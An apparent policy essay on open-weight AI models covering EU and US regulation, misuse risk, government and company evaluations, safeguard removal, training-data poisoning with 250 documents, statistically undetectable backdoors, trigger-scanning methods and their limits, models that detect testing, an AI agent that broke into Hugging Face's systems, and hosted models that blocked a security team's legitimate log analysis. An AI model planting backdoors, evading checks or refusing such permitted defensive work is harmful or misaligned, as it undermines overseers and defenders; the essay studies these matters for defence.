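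This objection seems right, but it doesn't mean the EU should require providers to publish the data itself. Legislators could keep the exemption for the technical file, which goes to the authorities in confidence, and still make providers of open models describe their data to their users. That would be closer to the OSAID's requirement for data information and would not force anyone to publish medical records or other people's books.

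The exemption currently gives companies no strong reason to mislabel their models, but the label may soon be worth more. In June 2026 the Commission announced an Open Source Strategy that promotes open source in public administration. Baker recommends that the EU fund only AI projects that meet the OSAID. Projects would get more money and computing power if they reached the higher classes of the Model Openness Framework or met a standard for digital public goods, which requires all the data. Under this policy, Qwen3 would be exempt from paperwork under the Act but ineligible for a grant. Baker also wants a public body to check that products claiming the Act's exemptions meet published criteria. The 2025 guidelines provide criteria for models, but providers still judge for themselves whether they qualify, subject to later review by the AI Office.

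### What the 2026 amendments changed

The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation meant to simplify it. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the changes took effect on 27 July. The Commission's updated copy of Article 53 marks no changes to the duties or the exemption. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* also finds that the amendments rolled back nothing already in force.

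A separate exemption for AI systems also remains. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks every addition and deletion, shows no change to its wording. The Act does not apply to systems under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, involve practices the Act prohibits, or are subject to its transparency rules for products such as chatbots and deepfake generators. For example, an open-source program that sorts holiday photographs would be exempt, but one that ranks job applicants generally would not.

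The amendments indirectly narrowed the exemption by lengthening the list of prohibited practices. The new prohibitions cover systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. As Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains, a provider may not place a system on the market for this purpose, or without reasonable measures to prevent such output. Releasing the system under an open licence does not exempt the provider. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply, and it remains unclear which measures are reasonable for an image generator that users can modify. A developer who publishes only weights might argue that it has released a model and not a system, but one who packages them as a ready-to-use program could hardly make that argument.

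The amendments also postponed most duties for high-risk systems, including open-source ones, until December 2027 or August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the AI Office now has a larger role in enforcement.

### American definitions

In July 2024 an agency of the US Commerce Department reported on "dual-use foundation models with widely available model weights", meaning powerful, broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security and whose weights the public could obtain. The agency advised against restricting such releases for the time being and proposed that the government monitor the risks. President Biden had commissioned the report in an executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

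The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged "open-source and open-weight" models, which it described together as models that developers make freely available for anyone in the world to download and modify. DeepSeek-V4 and Olmo 3 both fit this description, and the plan had no separate name for models released with their training data. Like the 2024 report, the plan was a policy document, and meeting its definition did not change a developer's legal rights.

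As of August 2026, open-weight models from American companies were reportedly exempt from the US government's voluntary safety review of new frontier models (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). This is nearly the reverse of the European approach, where the most powerful models lose their exemption however open they are. The White House had no plans to publish the review framework, so outsiders can't check how it defines an open-weight model or why it exempts them.

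Officials have also used export law to restrict AI models, though not published weights. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its Claude models to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationalities as they logged in, so it switched the models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The government lifted the controls within weeks. It couldn't have cut off access to an open-weight model this way, because a developer can't switch off copies of the weights that other people hold. Khawam concludes that export controls can still help with open weights, but only at the right points in the chain.

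### Proposals to restrict Chinese models

Much of the American debate is about where a model comes from. An interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, a register of organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. How listing would affect open weights is uncertain. The news report *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) states that listing would block American access to a laboratory's technology, but the list mainly controls what Americans send to a company, and it is not obvious that downloading published weights sends the company anything.

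By July officials were instead considering procurement limits and security warnings that would discourage companies from using Chinese models without banning them. Chow (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* that Nvidia, Meta and other American companies signed a letter that month against "premature restrictions on open models".

Two proposals in Congress would restrict government use. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes both:

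- The China FIREWALL Act, which two members of the House introduced on 1 October 2026, would forbid federal agencies to use or buy AI models from "foreign entities of concern", or software that relies on those models. Agencies would have to remove any they already have, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research.
- Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 would bar the Department of Defense from using models associated with ten named companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. It would also cover "derivative models", which people make from a restricted model by fine-tuning it, merging it with others, compressing its weights or training a new model on its output.

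Neither chamber's version of the 2027 defence bill was law by mid-October. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) notes that the full House had passed its version, while the Senate's had only come through committee. On 20 November, a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recommended an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models, better tracking of which models organisations are running, and penalties for illicitly extracting the abilities of American models. These recommendations do not yet restrict anyone.

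A permissive licence would make no difference under either proposal. The MIT licence allows an American company to fine-tune DeepSeek-V4, run it on its own servers and sell the result, but the company could not sell that product to the Pentagon. This would be true even if the company had removed whatever worried the government, because the restriction in section 1651 depends on a model's ancestry and not on its behaviour.

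A rule based on a model's ancestry is also hard to apply when developers publish so little about how they made their models. Fine-tuned weights often resemble the original closely enough for an expert to recognise them, but a new model trained on another model's answers has entirely different weights. An official would need an account of the new model's training data to know whether it was a derivative. According to the House report, much American use of Chinese models is hard to track. Legislators who want to exclude derivative models therefore have a reason to require the kind of disclosure the OSI wants, although neither proposal requires it, as Zhou describes them.

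The frontier-AI bills pending in Congress raise a different problem because they would let the government stop a dangerous model. A regulator can let a company launch a hosted model and order changes later, but any effective decision about an open-weight model has to come before publication. If weights count as speech under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, requiring permission to publish them could be a prior restraint, which American courts rarely accept. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections regardless. The argument that weights are merely instructions for a calculation weakens the case for copyright in them, and it could also weaken a developer's case that they are speech.

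## The argument that releasing weights increases risk

Anthropic could switch off two of its Claude models in June 2026, but DeepSeek could not do the same with V4. People who think that releasing weights increases risk start from this difference. They argue as follows:

1. A developer can't recall weights that it has published.
2. People who hold the weights can remove the model's safeguards and use it where the developer can't see them.
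3. A sufficiently capable model gives substantial help to people who want to do serious harm.
4. Publishing the weights of such a model therefore adds a risk that the developer could have avoided by letting people use the model only on servers it controls.

The argument is about weights, not licences or training data, so it applies to Llama 4 as much as to DeepSeek-V4. It also depends on how capable a model is, and someone could accept it and still think that no model released so far has been capable enough for the risk to matter.

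### What a developer gives up

Even people who see many benefits in open models accept that release is irreversible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include staff of Meta, Hugging Face and the OSI, describes it that way. A developer can ask a website to take down its files, but can't delete the copies people have already made or stop them from sharing those copies through peer-to-peer networks.

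The developer also can no longer see what people do with the model. They may run it on their own machines, on rented general-purpose servers, or through a company that specialises in hosting models. A specialist host knows which models it runs, so a developer could arrange for it to do some monitoring, but anyone with suitable hardware can avoid such hosts. People who run their own copy can also get round the model's safeguards, as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) warns in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

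Closed access is not secure either. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, found that sophisticated attackers could still bypass safeguards about half the time with ten attempts. Anthropic analysed 832 of the accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

However, a company that controls access can limit how often an attacker tries. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a 50% chance over ten attempts would mean about 7% for each one:

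1 − (1 − 0.067)¹⁰ ≈ 0.5

A company that closed an account after three attempts would then reduce that attacker's chance to about 19%. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker can open another account. But there is no account to close when the model runs on the attacker's own computer. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid its monitoring.

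### Marginal risk

The main reply is that release, though irreversible, should be judged by how much harm it adds. Kapoor and colleagues define the marginal risk of open models as how much they increase the risk from intentional misuse beyond that from closed models or existing technologies such as web search. A model that helps someone write a scam e-mail adds little risk if thousands of websites already offer equally good examples.

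Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, scams, cyberattacks and biological weapons. They found that in most cases earlier studies had not clearly assessed the marginal risk. The survey dates from February 2024, when Llama 2 was a prominent open model, so the finding is a poor guide to the models of 2026. Their method for assessing marginal risk is still useful. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the method's six steps, which can be applied to a recent case.

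On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), concerns "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let a language model carry out an attack with hacking tools. Security teams originally used such programs to test their own defences. News reports by Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, and Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, supply most of what the six steps need:

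1. Specify the threat. A criminal directs an agent at an organisation's internet-facing systems. An analyst at the security company CrowdStrike described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker gave only rudimentary instructions. The agent found and exploited a common type of database flaw within 90 minutes.
2. Assess the risk without open models. Criminals could already exploit these weaknesses, none of which the NCSC considers novel. They could also buy illegally resold access to closed models.
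3. Assess the existing defences. The NCSC thinks that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. The attacks are also "noisy", which makes them easy to detect.
4. Estimate what open models add. Agents work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. The NCSC attributes the low cost to the frameworks together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Without open models, some attackers would turn to resellers and others might give up.
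5. Ask how hard it is to defend against the added risk. The remedies are well known, but many organisations have neglected them for years. The NCSC's David Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term.
6. State the uncertainties. The NCSC groups open models with resold access, so its finding doesn't reveal how many attacks depended on open models. Future frameworks may also be harder to detect.

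Open models probably do add risk in this case, by making familiar attacks cheaper and more frequent. Because the attacks are familiar, defenders know what to do about them. That is less reassuring for a hospital that has not taken those steps, since an attack through an old weakness can shut down its computers as effectively as one through a new weakness.

Few assessments complete all these steps. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what was already available.

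### OpenAI's worst-case study

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI made an unusually thorough attempt to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the work. Until then, developers had usually tested the version they were about to release, for example by counting how often it refused harmful requests.

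The researchers imagined an attacker with expert staff, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They took the larger version of gpt-oss, produced a variant that almost never refused requests, and trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They did not release these variants.

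According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could bring the model up to the level the company calls "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. It also wanted to know whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the model did not reach High in either field. On the company's four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the other three. One of the four used 52 laboratory procedures that scientists had carried out themselves and were not online, so a model could not look up the answers. On outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, the altered model did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better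 than DeepSeek's R1 with web access.

In cybersecurity, the altered model scored below o3 on every test. Neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking puzzle to solve three quarters of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker trying to stay hidden on a live network.

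On the second question, OpenAI found that on most biology tests another open model already scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss. The altered version was generally the most capable open model, but the researchers had not given the other models the same extra training, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added. But an attacker with more data or better tools might have made the model more capable than OpenAI did. Most of the tests were also harmless substitutes for the tasks a real attacker would face, and OpenAI was assessing its own product.

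Wallace and colleagues also identify a weakness in judging releases by marginal risk. If each new open model scores three points higher than the previous best on a test of dangerous abilities, every developer can truthfully say that its release added only three points, even though ten releases raise the best score by 30. The researchers therefore recommend considering absolute risk as well.

### Government tests of Chinese models

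The most capable open-weight models of 2026 have mostly come from China, and government institutes have tested several of them. CAISI examined GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June, and judged it to be probably the most capable open-weight model at that time. It judged the model's overall abilities to be similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, and its hacking abilities to be similar to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026.

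GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved developing working attacks on known flaws, without stating a malicious purpose, it never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese models. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that a 2025 evaluation found DeepSeek's models far easier to manipulate than American ones.

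A month later, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In one test, described in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven.

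In another test, the models tried to exploit 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models gained the ability to run any code in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

The simulated network was designed with a route for attackers and had no active defenders, so a model that can complete the test may fail against a well-run company. UK AISI and CAISI nevertheless concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone gave it initial access. That goes beyond the modest hacking abilities OpenAI found in gpt-oss a year earlier, although the two studies used different tests.

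The evaluators turned off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. An attacker may therefore have to choose between a stronger model that often refuses and a weaker one that helps, so an open model can add risk even when closed models are more capable.

Biology is harder to assess because people can also misuse specialised AI tools. According to BISI's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools have high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those are fully open source. Only 3% of 375 tools surveyed had any safeguards. Any estimate of the marginal risk of an open language model in biology has to account for the tools people already have. But novices may find these tools hard to use, and a language model might add risk by explaining them.

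According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the report also finds that people can still circumvent AI models' safeguards, and that open-weight models are particularly susceptible to this.

### The gap between open and closed models

Several groups have estimated how far open models trail closed ones. They usually take the best open model's score and measure how long ago a closed model first reached it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects one research group's estimates, and *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a government figure from UK AISI, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports another from CAISI.

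| Estimate | Abilities compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average since January |
| CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2, July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, August 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
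| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The two figures for GLM-5.2 come from comparing its release date with those of the closed models that CAISI considered similar. Open models do better on public benchmarks than on private ones, perhaps because their developers have prepared for the public questions. The private figures may therefore be a better guide to how the models perform on unfamiliar tasks.

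All of these estimates are under a year. If a closed model becomes able to do something dangerous, an open model will probably be able to do the same within months. Defenders can use that time to fix the flaws the closed model finds.

A short gap also limits what one developer can achieve by withholding its weights, because another may soon release an equally capable model. The argument that release increases risk therefore supports rules for every leading developer more strongly than it supports criticism of a single release. Such rules would have to cover both China and the United States, which no pending American bill could do alone.

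### Safeguards that might survive release

A developer might avoid the problem of removable safeguards by never teaching the model the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on unfiltered text and the others on text from which they had removed biology documents that might be relevant to weapons.

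In the full version of the filter, a program first searched each document for terms from a list. If it found at least two, a small language model judged whether to remove the document. More than 90% of documents passed the word search and did not go to the model, so filtering needed less than 1% of the computing power used for training. A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed everything the word search flagged, which was 8% to 9% of the documents.

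The researchers measured the result with multiple-choice questions on harmless facts related to dangerous ones. The original questions were too easy to guess, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%. The researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a second test in which the model could not compare the options.

The filtered models scored near chance on the second test but matched the unfiltered model on general knowledge. The researchers then fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The models still resisted learning it after 10,000 rounds of training, more than ten times as many as earlier safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back either, which is useful for open models because many people will fine-tune them for innocent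 purposes.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could use a passage containing the answer about as well as an unfiltered model could. Adding another safeguard helped, but no combination they tried resisted every attack. They note that if a search engine can find such a passage for the model, a person could find it too, which limits how much the model helps.

It is also unclear how well filtering would work for larger models or other dangers. Before training gpt-oss, OpenAI cut several of its biology datasets by about half. The model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without such a cut. Removing half of the material may be too little. Filtering might also be less effective against hacking. Most of gpt-oss's failures in the hacking tests came from general problems, such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools,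 so a developer could hardly prevent hacking by removing security texts without also making the model worse at ordinary programming.

Filtering also makes a model less useful to legitimate users, such as vaccine researchers who may need the removed knowledge. A company with a closed model could filter the training data and then give researchers it trusts access to a separate database. The developer of an open-weight model can't treat trusted researchers differently, because everyone gets the same weights.

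Unlike many safeguards, filtering is compatible with publishing the training data, because the dangerous documents have already been removed. O'Brien and colleagues released theirs. But someone with the data, the training code and enough money could add the missing documents and retrain from scratch. Using the earlier method of estimation, this would cost about $32,000 for a model like theirs and millions for one like DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The FSF wants users to be able to retrain models, and as retraining becomes cheaper, filtering will protect less.

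### Staged release

A developer can also release a model in stages and stop if a stage reveals a problem. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing the smallest version in February and the largest in November. Two students at Brown University rebuilt the largest version and released their copy in August, so OpenAI's last delay did little to limit access to a model of that size.

Researchers have since proposed more systematic versions. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) examined other ways to pursue the aims of open source. *Beyond the binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, proposes tiered release, in which a model's degree of openness depends on how well its developer has demonstrated that it is safe. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* would require the most testing, including an outside audit, for any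 open release that surpassed the best closed models.

Moonshot AI made Kimi K3 available on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July, so even a short delay before publishing weights can leave time for some outside testing. But the way the model was hosted limited the evaluators to a selection of their hacking tests, and they based their overall estimate of its hacking ability on a single benchmark.

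A longer delay would allow better tests, and defenders could use the hosted model in the meantime to find and fix their weaknesses. But the developer still can't withdraw the weights after the final stage, and tests can't settle how dangerous a model will become later. Some models can now detect when they are being tested, which makes good results harder to trust. Attackers may also build better tools around a model after its release. Johnson reports that skilled users with sophisticated software can turn even easily accessible open models, such as DeepSeek's, into powerful hacking tools.

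The free-software definition does not say when a developer must publish. A company could keep its model on its own servers for six months, then release everything under a free licence, and the model would be free software from that day. Until then, its users would have no copy to study or change, which is Stallman's objection to hosted programs. If approved researchers received the weights in the meantime but could not share them, they would still lack freedom 2, the freedom to redistribute copies.

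### Freedom 0 and public law

A developer who grants freedom 0 deliberately gives up control over how people use a model. Someone who used DeepSeek-V4 to break into a hospital's network would not breach the MIT licence. Free-software advocates accept this and argue that public law, not a licence, should forbid harmful acts. Breaking into the network is already a crime, whatever software the attacker uses.

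Malicious users can ignore a licence's restrictions, which is a good argument against including them. Once a developer has decided to publish weights, also granting freedom 0 probably adds little risk.

The answer is weaker against people who think the developer should not publish the weights at all. Criminal law mostly acts after the harm, and only against people the authorities can identify and reach. That may be acceptable for fraud, but not for an attack that could kill thousands of people. A legislature could also decide that publishing the weights of certain models is too dangerous and ban it. Free-software advocates could oppose that law on its merits, but they could not object, as they did to Meta's licence, that a company was making decisions that belong to elected legislatures.

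## The argument that openness reduces risk

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives them to security teams, researchers and rival companies as well as to attackers. Supporters of open models think this makes AI safer on balance, and they give three separate reasons:

- Scrutiny: outsiders can look for flaws and hidden behaviour in a model they hold.
- Defence and independence: organisations can protect themselves with a model that no supplier can withdraw.
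- Spread of power: a few companies can't control AI if many others can run and adapt good models.

A release can support one of these arguments without supporting the others. A hospital can run DeepSeek-V4 on its own computers, for example, but its staff can learn little about how DeepSeek made the model.

### What public source code did and did not catch

The argument from scrutiny comes from software security, where many people hold that public source code is safer because anyone can check it. The best-known recent test is the backdoor in xz, a free program for compressing files. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years helping the program's overworked maintainer and gained the right to publish new versions. In early 2024 the contributor released two versions containing a hidden way to take control of a computer. On some Linux systems the program that handles remote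 logins also loads xz's code, so the backdoor could have given attackers access to a great many servers.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the xz backdoor after noticing during a database test that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings on 29 March 2024, when the backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora but not their stable releases. Nobody had found it by reading the source code. The attacker had hidden the malicious instructions in files that looked like the program's test data, and had put the piece that activated them only in the packaged release, not in the public repository where people review changes.

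Public source code did not prevent the attack on xz, and luck played a large part in its discovery. But Freund, who did not work on xz, could investigate without anyone's permission. He could take the program apart and compare the packaged release with the repository, and once he published his findings, everyone could go back to an earlier version.

The attacker had put the instructions in a part of xz that reviewers could not read, and an open-weight model consists almost entirely of such material. People who have the weights can notice odd behaviour and examine the calculations behind it, as Freund did with the slow logins, but they have no source material to compare those calculations with.

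### What researchers can find in the weights

Researchers who hold the weights can record and alter what happens inside a model as it runs, which hosted services seldom allow. *LLM Forensics* (2026), a study from the French research institute Inria, used this access to examine models that switch from English to French or German when a trigger, a certain sequence of words, appears. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break a model's internal activity into many features. Some features identified prompts containing the trigger almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger were not always the ones that controlled the switch. Suppressing certain other features stopped the model from switching language, and activating some made it switch without the trigger.

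Unlike the Inria researchers, an auditor usually would not know the trigger in advance. In February, Microsoft (2026) published research on a scanner for this situation. Language models tend to memorise some of their training text, so the scanner gets a model to reproduce such text, looks for recurring fragments, and ranks them by their effect on the model. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 tampered models that had a fixed hidden response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. None of the models had more than 14 billion weights, and the scanner may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

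The scanner's first step can also fail. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested it on a model with a hidden reaction to people who seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the hidden behaviour.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, tested several methods on roughly 800 tampered models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. They assumed that the auditor has the weights and knows what sort of misbehaviour to look for, but has neither the training data nor a clean version of the model, and does not know whether anyone has tampered with it. Three methods that use a model's internal calculations to search for a trigger never found the right one, but instead found general jailbreaks, which are inputs that get round a model's safeguards without reproducing the trigger.

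A cruder method did better. The researchers added each of about 24,000 candidate strings to some 150 prompts and ranked the strings by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger stood out wherever the tampering had worked, but the researchers had included it among the candidates. An auditor could test every individual word this way, which would take about 3.6 million responses, but 24,000 words make 576 million possible pairs, and a trigger can be a whole sentence. One group of models had no trigger phrase and instead became hostile whenever a particular famous person came up.

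Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every case, though a model that is unusually easy to jailbreak should arouse suspicion. Outsiders who have the weights can therefore learn something about a model's safety, but a clean result does not show that the model is safe. A company with a closed model can let auditors do the same work, but it chooses the auditors, whereas anyone could run these tests on DeepSeek-V4.

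Finding a flaw is also useful only if somebody can fix it. A company that hosts its own model can fix the flaw for every customer at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish better weights, but people may keep using the old ones, or versions that others fine-tuned from them.

### An experiment with 250 documents

Attackers can tamper with a model without working for its developer, because much training data comes from public web pages that other people can edit. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many documents an attacker would need. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

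Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 tampered documents into the training data to make each model produce gibberish after a certain phrase and behave normally otherwise. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest models. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, which would have made large models harder to attack.

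Gibberish is a fairly harmless result, and the researchers did not test whether the behaviour would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. When they continued training some models on clean text, a similar hidden behaviour slowly weakened. The later *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that tampering can survive assistant training even when all the data used in it is clean.

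Would anyone have noticed the 250 documents if the training data had been public? Probably not by reading it. The tampered documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the others were about as long, the largest models' data contained some 155 million documents, and about one in 620,000 was bad. Someone who read 10,000 of them at random would have had a 1.6% chance of seeing even one:

1 − (1 − 1/620,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.016

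A program can check every document and would easily spot long stretches of gibberish. But an attacker could choose text that looks ordinary, and *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* describes properties that make its attack hard to filter. Souly and colleagues also cite a method in which the training text never contains the response the model learns.

The training data becomes much more useful once somebody suspects a problem. If a bank noticed its model behaving strangely whenever a certain phrase appeared, it could search the data for the phrase, find the documents, see which websites they came from and warn other developers who had used the same sites. With only the weights, it could report the behaviour but not where it came from. Souly and colleagues point out that the attacker has to choose the documents first, and the defender can inspect both the data and the model afterwards.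 When a developer keeps its data secret, only that developer can inspect both.

Allbery's hope that people could build tools to search training data for hidden bias therefore seems reasonable if they know roughly what to look for, but optimistic otherwise.

All of this assumes an honest developer and an outside attacker. A dishonest developer could leave the tampered documents out of the published data, or might not need to tamper with the data at all. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, study networks whose first layer is a fixed set of random numbers. They prove that a developer can hide a secret in these numbers and use it to make the network treat very different inputs as almost the same. Even someone with all the weights and unlimited computing power could hardly distinguish the tampered network from an honest one, and the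 training data and the rest of the training process are identical.

Ordinary language models do not meet the conditions of this proof. An earlier paper, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), reached a related result for simpler networks, assuming that the person checking for a backdoor has limited computing power. That result holds even if the developer must use prescribed data and a prescribed training method.

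In both cases the developer can cheat only when choosing the random numbers. Someone who retrained the network with their own random numbers would remove the backdoor without having to detect it. The FSF wants users to be able to retrain for reasons of freedom, and this is a security reason for the same demand. Being able to retrain helps only where somebody can afford the training run.

### The open letter of July 2026

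The arguments about defence and power became prominent in July 2026, after Kimi K3 came close to the best American models. On 24 July a group of companies argued against "premature restrictions" in an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026) connects the letter to a report that some officials in the Trump administration wanted to limit the use of models like Kimi K3.

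The signatories argued that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions use advanced AI without training a model themselves, and keep customers from being locked into one supplier. They also argued that defenders need models as capable as attackers' models, and that relying on a few closed models is dangerous because each is a single point of failure and can go wrong in ways outsiders can't see. They acknowledged that a developer loses control of weights it has published, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They asked the government to widen access to computing power and invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, but did not ask developers to publish their training data.

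Reports disagree about who signed the letter because the list kept growing. It began with 25 names, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. That day, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026) noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not signed. A day later, TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reported that OpenAI had joined, and by 27 July Google had too, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). By 3 August, the copy on Microsoft's website, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had more than 270 signatories, including Amazon and SpaceX but not Anthropic.

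Many of them stood to gain from open models. Shepard (2026) observed in *Fortune* that wider use of open models could raise sales of Nvidia's chips. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, adds that Nvidia benefits if many companies train models and none is large enough to design its own chips. Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing models, and academics, including Artzi, need open models for their research. On the other side, open models threaten the high valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, deliberately leaves Google out of the discussion. These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they do not show which are true.

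Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a statement on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he agreed with the letter about access, control and, at least for some uses, competition. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

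### Defence and independence

The best example for the letter's signatories was an attack that Hugging Face had just disclosed. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous AI agent broke into the company's systems in July through a malicious dataset. The agent collected passwords and other credentials and spread through several groups of servers over a weekend.

The company's staff wanted to use language models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and work out what the agent had done. They first tried leading hosted models, but the log was full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a security team from an attacker. The staff then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own servers. They finished in hours instead of days, and none of the credentials in the log left the company.

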